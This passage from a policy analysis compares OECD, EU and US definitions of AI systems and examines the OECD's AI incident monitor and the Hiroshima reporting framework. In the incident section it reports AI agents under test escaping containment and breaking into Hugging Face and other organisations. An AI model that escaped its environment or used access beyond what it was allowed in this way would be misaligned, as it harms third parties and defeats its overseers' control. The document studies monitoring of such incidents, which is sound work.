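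The Commission excludes a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. The OECD doesn't discuss this example, but it calls its definition "inclusive" and says that it covers both simple and complex systems. The Commission accepts that such programs may technically rely on machine learning, but excludes them because a basic statistical rule can match their performance. One could instead argue that taking an average isn't inference at all. For some optimisation software, the Commission also treats many years of established use as a sign that the system is outside the definition. Neither performance nor length of use is a criterion in the wording that the EU shares with the OECD.

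These distinctions could affect credit scoring, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Lenders often use logistic regression, an old statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome such as default. The Council's 2022 position counted logistic regression as machine learning. The 2025 guidelines mention it among methods outside the definition, but in a passage about mathematical optimisation, so it is unclear whether a credit scoring system based on it would count as an AI system. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”*, called the definition opaque and said the guidelines "muddy the waters further".

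The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission has said it will update the guidelines as new cases arise. Because the Act's requirements depend on risk, most systems that meet the definition face none, so for many developers the disagreement will never matter.

The Commission has not misused the OECD's text, because the OECD expected regulators to narrow the definition and wrote that they might need additional criteria for particular contexts. The Commission cites the OECD's memorandum for the distinction between building a system and using it, and interprets "infers how to" in the same broad way. This is good evidence that EU officials use the OECD's work. But the difference in scope weakens Sheehan's argument that common terms make national rules compatible, since a country that followed the OECD's definition and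 explanation would regulate systems that the EU does not.

The OECD offers less help with the Act's distinction between an AI model and an AI system. The Act gives their providers different duties, so a company that adds a filter to someone else's chatbot, for example, may need to know whether it has changed the model or only the system around it. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found that the OECD's use of "model" had shifted. In 2019 the word meant a representation of a system's environment. By 2024 the OECD also used it for a component of the system and for almost any function that turns inputs into outputs. Sun and colleagues propose limiting "model" to the trained parameters and architecture, and treating the interface and everything else as part of the system. The OECD's loose usage is reasonable in a document that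 expressly leaves questions of liability to governments, but it causes difficulty once a law relies on the distinction.

### Take-up beyond the EU

The OECD says that the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations also use its definition. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, follows the current 2023 version most closely. Article 2 of its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence repeats that version almost word for word, with "may influence" in place of "can influence". The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it binds only the parties that ratify it.

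Congress put the 2019 version into US law in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, adding some detail from the OECD's expert group and leaving out the reference to autonomy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used this statutory definition. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but his own AI order that month referred to the same statute. The definition survived a change of government, which supports the OECD's case. However, it still requires "human-defined objectives" and doesn't mention content. Trump's order used this old wording more than a year after the United States had approved the new wording at the OECD.

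The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also drew on the 2019 text. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 describes its definition as adapted from the OECD's Recommendation and an international technical standard. This shows that US officials found the OECD's wording useful, but the framework is voluntary, so the definition does not bind companies.

The claim about the United Nations is the hardest to support. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, defines AI systems differently in its 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI, as information-processing technologies whose models and algorithms give them a capacity to learn and perform cognitive tasks. The General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI lists the stages of an AI system's life cycle but doesn't define the term. The UN scientific panel uses nearly the same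 wording as the OECD without crediting it, but this doesn't commit any member state to the definition.

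## Monitoring AI incidents and company practice

The OECD also wants other bodies to rely on its monitoring, which consists of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), based on news reports, and the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire on risk management. Monitoring data are useful only if the method behind them is sound, whereas a government can adopt a definition just by copying it.

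### What counts as an incident

In May 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. It defined an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The definitions cover injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. For example, if hospital software recommends a dangerous dose, the event is an incident if a patient falls ill as a result and a hazard if a pharmacist catches the mistake in time.

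The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents", which it defines by much the same kinds of harm as the OECD does but with higher thresholds, such as death or serious harm to health. A company using the OECD's definition would therefore record many incidents that it need not report in the EU. The EU's negotiators settled their text before the OECD published its definition, so they probably did not take these categories from the OECD.

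### How AIM finds incidents

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software runs the whole process once a day:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events tagged with AI concepts such as facial recognition, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
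3. The models repeat the sorting on the text of each article, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, even if the models first called it an incident.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, industry and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, which AIM selects by the outlets' ranking in their countries.
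5. AIM compares the new summary with those of existing entries and picks out the ten closest in meaning. A model decides whether the event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new entry.

AIM adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that the software is likely to classify later articles about the same event as a separate one.

The vote in the third step makes an event's label depend on what journalists chose to write about. If an AI system does real damage but most of the coverage discusses what might happen next, the event can be labelled a hazard.

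In early December 2026 the OECD's description still listed GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o as the models that sort news and o3-mini as the one that writes and merges entries. OpenAI had released all three by January 2025, and by July 2026 it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. Sorting news is fairly easy, so older models may do it adequately, but the description may also be out of date. It lists three categories, while the explanation attached to the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an AIM entry from August, also mentions "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". The OECD seems to have changed how it sorts news without updating the description, so outsiders can't tell which models now produce the counts.

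### One attack, nine entries

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The table compares the dates of these events with the dates of AIM's entries on them.

| Case | When it happened | When the companies disclosed it | Dates of AIM entries |
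|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Around 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | 21, 25, 28 (two entries) and 31 July; 6, 10 and 23 August; 6 September |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | April to July | 30 July | 30 July; 1 September |

The disclosure dates for the first case come from *Incident 1604* in the AI Incident Database, a separate record that human editors compile from public submissions. The earliest AIM entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated the day OpenAI named its models as the cause, so AIM was prompt once the story broke. It was equally prompt with Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), since the first OECD entry on that case has the same date as the disclosure.

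But AIM dates events by their news coverage, so its monthly counts reflect when incidents were reported, not when they happened. Moyo (2026), in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, reported that Anthropic's incidents went back to April. The company found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and a monitor that relies on news reports could not have detected them until the company published the results. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of those may not meet the OECD's definition, but AIM could not count them individually from the news in any case.

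At least nine AIM entries mention the attack on Hugging Face, while the AI Incident Database has one entry on it with 12 reports attached. Not all nine are pure duplicates, since the OECD entry of 6 September adds the takeover of a German wiki and the one of 10 August also covers models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. The four-day window explains some of the repetition, because new details kept emerging for weeks. It doesn't explain the two OECD entries dated 28 July, which the comparison of summaries should have merged.

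The entries also give inconsistent accounts of what happened. The explanation in the first one classes the attack as disruption of critical infrastructure, which is a broad reading of that term for a platform that hosts AI models. The OECD entry of 25 July calls it harm to property. On 31 July, the explanation in the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classed the case as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred, although the summary directly above it reported breaches at two companies. The explanation refers to a single article, while the summary can draw on three, which may explain the inconsistency. Careful readers can spot these errors because the OECD publishes the explanations and marks them as AI-generated, but people who download only the totals can't.

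### The rise from 92 to 324

Cormann has put the average number of incidents and hazards at 92 a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, about 3.5 times as many. It is tempting to conclude that AI became much more dangerous in those three years. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why the count can't show this. A count of reported incidents combines how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how likely the harm is to be noticed and reported:

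reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

The roughly 3.5-fold rise in reported incidents between 2022 and 2025 is compatible with AI becoming either safer or more dangerous per use. If AI use rose fourfold and the share of harms reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 12%. If use only doubled and that share stayed the same, harm per use rose by about 76%. If use doubled and the press also became twice as likely to report each case, harm per use again fell by about 12%.

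A fourfold rise in use is plausible for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Other kinds of AI in the database, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, may have grown at quite different rates, so no single usage figure would suit the whole count.

Mengesha and colleagues also work through the real case of US chatbot users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They searched AIM for reports of chatbots that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. From usage data, they estimated that about 2.4 million conversations went wrong in this way in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. All conversations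 on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%, even though the number that went wrong rose and AIM's raw matches increased almost tenfold.

These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot in the United States and assume that 0.15% of users had such conversations each week throughout the two years. The apparent improvement also rests on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. In a simulation that allowed for these uncertainties, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while use grew. Still, the example shows how far a count of news events can diverge from the underlying harm.

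The OECD partly concedes the point on AIM's front page, where it calls AIM an "automated media discourse monitor", still in beta, and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That fall doesn't show that AI became safer either, because a boom in business news about AI would also lower that share. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* is more careful with the data. It sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how each theme's share of the coverage changes. These shares are a reasonable guide to what worries the press.

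### The change of method in November 2024

The trend is also less reliable because AIM changed its method partway through. In November 2024, language models replaced the older machine learning techniques it had used to sort entries. The OECD says it is relabelling the earlier entries by the new method "to ensure consistency", but in December 2026 it still described that work as under way. Unless it had relabelled the 2022 entries before Cormann's figure came out, the two ends of the comparison come from different methods.

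Even complete relabelling may not solve the problem, because it can remove old entries that do not meet the definition but can't add events that the earlier software never collected. If the OECD only relabels its existing entries, the count for 2022 will stay too low or drop further, and the rise will look steeper than it was. The OECD could resolve this by running the current method on the full news archive for 2022.

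The AI Incident Database did not go through the same change, so it offers a rough check on AIM's figures. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incident reports there rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more reports than all of 2024. AIM's rise works out at about 52% a year. The similarity suggests that AIM's new method did not cause most of its increase. But both databases depend mainly on the news, so comparing them can't show whether harm increased or only news coverage did.

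The OECD also gives inconsistent figures for AIM's current output. One is around 10 incidents and hazards a day, which fits Cormann's figure of 324 a month, and the other is an average of 30 a day.

### Why the two databases differ in size

When Mengesha and colleagues compared the databases in 2026, AIM had 14,530 entries and the AI Incident Database had 1,460. These totals are a poor measure of relative coverage because more than a third of AIM's entries, 5,312, are hazards, and many others are repeats or general articles about a type of harm. The AI Incident Database also includes near misses, but its editors try to give each incident one entry and sometimes group several related cases under one title.

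Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases of self-harm for 2025 in the AI Incident Database and three in AIM, although AIM is the larger database. The comparison isn't neutral, since the searches were not identical and one of the paper's authors, Sean McGregor, founded the AI Incident Database. But the paper is fair to AIM, concluding that even a database that counts some incidents repeatedly probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many other incidents never reach the news.

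Some kinds of harm are more likely to be missing than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American teenager has a good chance of making the news, but probably nobody will report a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people write in English. Collecting more articles won't correct this bias. For diffuse harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

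### The OECD's replies and plans

The OECD acknowledges that AIM probably captures only a subset of incidents and hazards, and that it doesn't verify the articles. In an earlier post making the case for AIM, it called media reports "only the tip of the iceberg". It defends AIM as a useful starting point, which is fair, since AIM is free, covers many countries and helps officials quickly find coverage of a case. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), published on the OECD's own site, uses AIM in this way, linking to an entry when it mentions the agents that escaped.

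The OECD plans to reduce the dependence on news by adding a form through which anyone could submit an incident and by using court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. Neither was in place in early December 2026, when the OECD's page described the form as "currently being developed" and the rulings as a next step. An older copy of the page has identical wording. Court rulings would be especially valuable because a judge has usually tested the facts, though rulings often come years after the harm.

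The submission form would follow the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), which sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. The framework is meant to ensure that an accident report from Japan contains the same basic information as one from Canada, so that the two can be compared. Countries may tailor it to their own laws, which makes it easier to accept but makes reports harder to compare if they change too much. The OECD takes some of AIM's fields, such as industry and affected stakeholders, from the framework, but the framework's publication doesn't show that governments use it.

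There is a clear need for a common reporting format. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 only the EU, California and New York had passed laws specifically requiring reports of AI incidents, and New York's takes effect in 2027. The two state laws apply only to a handful of leading developers, and none of the three laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. A common format would help these authorities compare cases, but they would first have to agree to share their reports.

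### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, organisations report what they do to prevent harm. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 launched a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to report on how organisations follow the code. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the resulting questionnaire covers seven themes, including risk evaluation, information security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers.

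The framework opened in February 2025 and produced 25 reports that year. In its April 2026 submission to the UN, the OECD attributed them to 9 organisations. This looks like a mistake, because the OECD's study of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, drew on submissions by 20 organisations. The 9 may be a count of something else, perhaps countries.

The OECD revised the questionnaire in 2026, adding tick-boxes alongside the written answers, simplifying it for small firms and including new questions about AI agents. It received 31 reports between June and September, more than in all of 2025. Organisations from the first round may have reported again, so adding the two figures could count some organisations twice.

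The respondents vary widely. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 build or deploy AI agents, from a few internal research agents to features across thousands of product releases. At least one respondent is a micro-enterprise. This breadth suits the OECD's aim of spreading good practice, but it makes the number of reports a poor measure of coverage. Reports from thirty small firms that use other companies' models would raise the total without showing how the developers of the most powerful systems behave. Because reporting is voluntary, a company with poor practices can also choose not to report.

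Of the 26 organisations with agents, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks that agents pose. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the model, the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. A government could act on this finding. Anthropic attributed its 2026 incidents to a misconfigured test environment, which an assessment of the model alone would probably miss.

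These figures are still self-reported. A ticked box shows that a company claims a practice, and the written answer may explain it, but neither shows that staff follow it under pressure. Publication gives organisations some reason to report accurately, because employees, customers and journalists can compare a report with what they know. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents the questionnaire as a complement to the EU's rules, which seems right, since the EU can demand documents from a company and the OECD can't.

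With the information it already has, the OECD could compare a company's answers on incident management with the incidents AIM lists for that company, then ask about any that the answers don't explain. It would first have to merge AIM's repeated entries, since AIM lists the same attack nine times under OpenAI.
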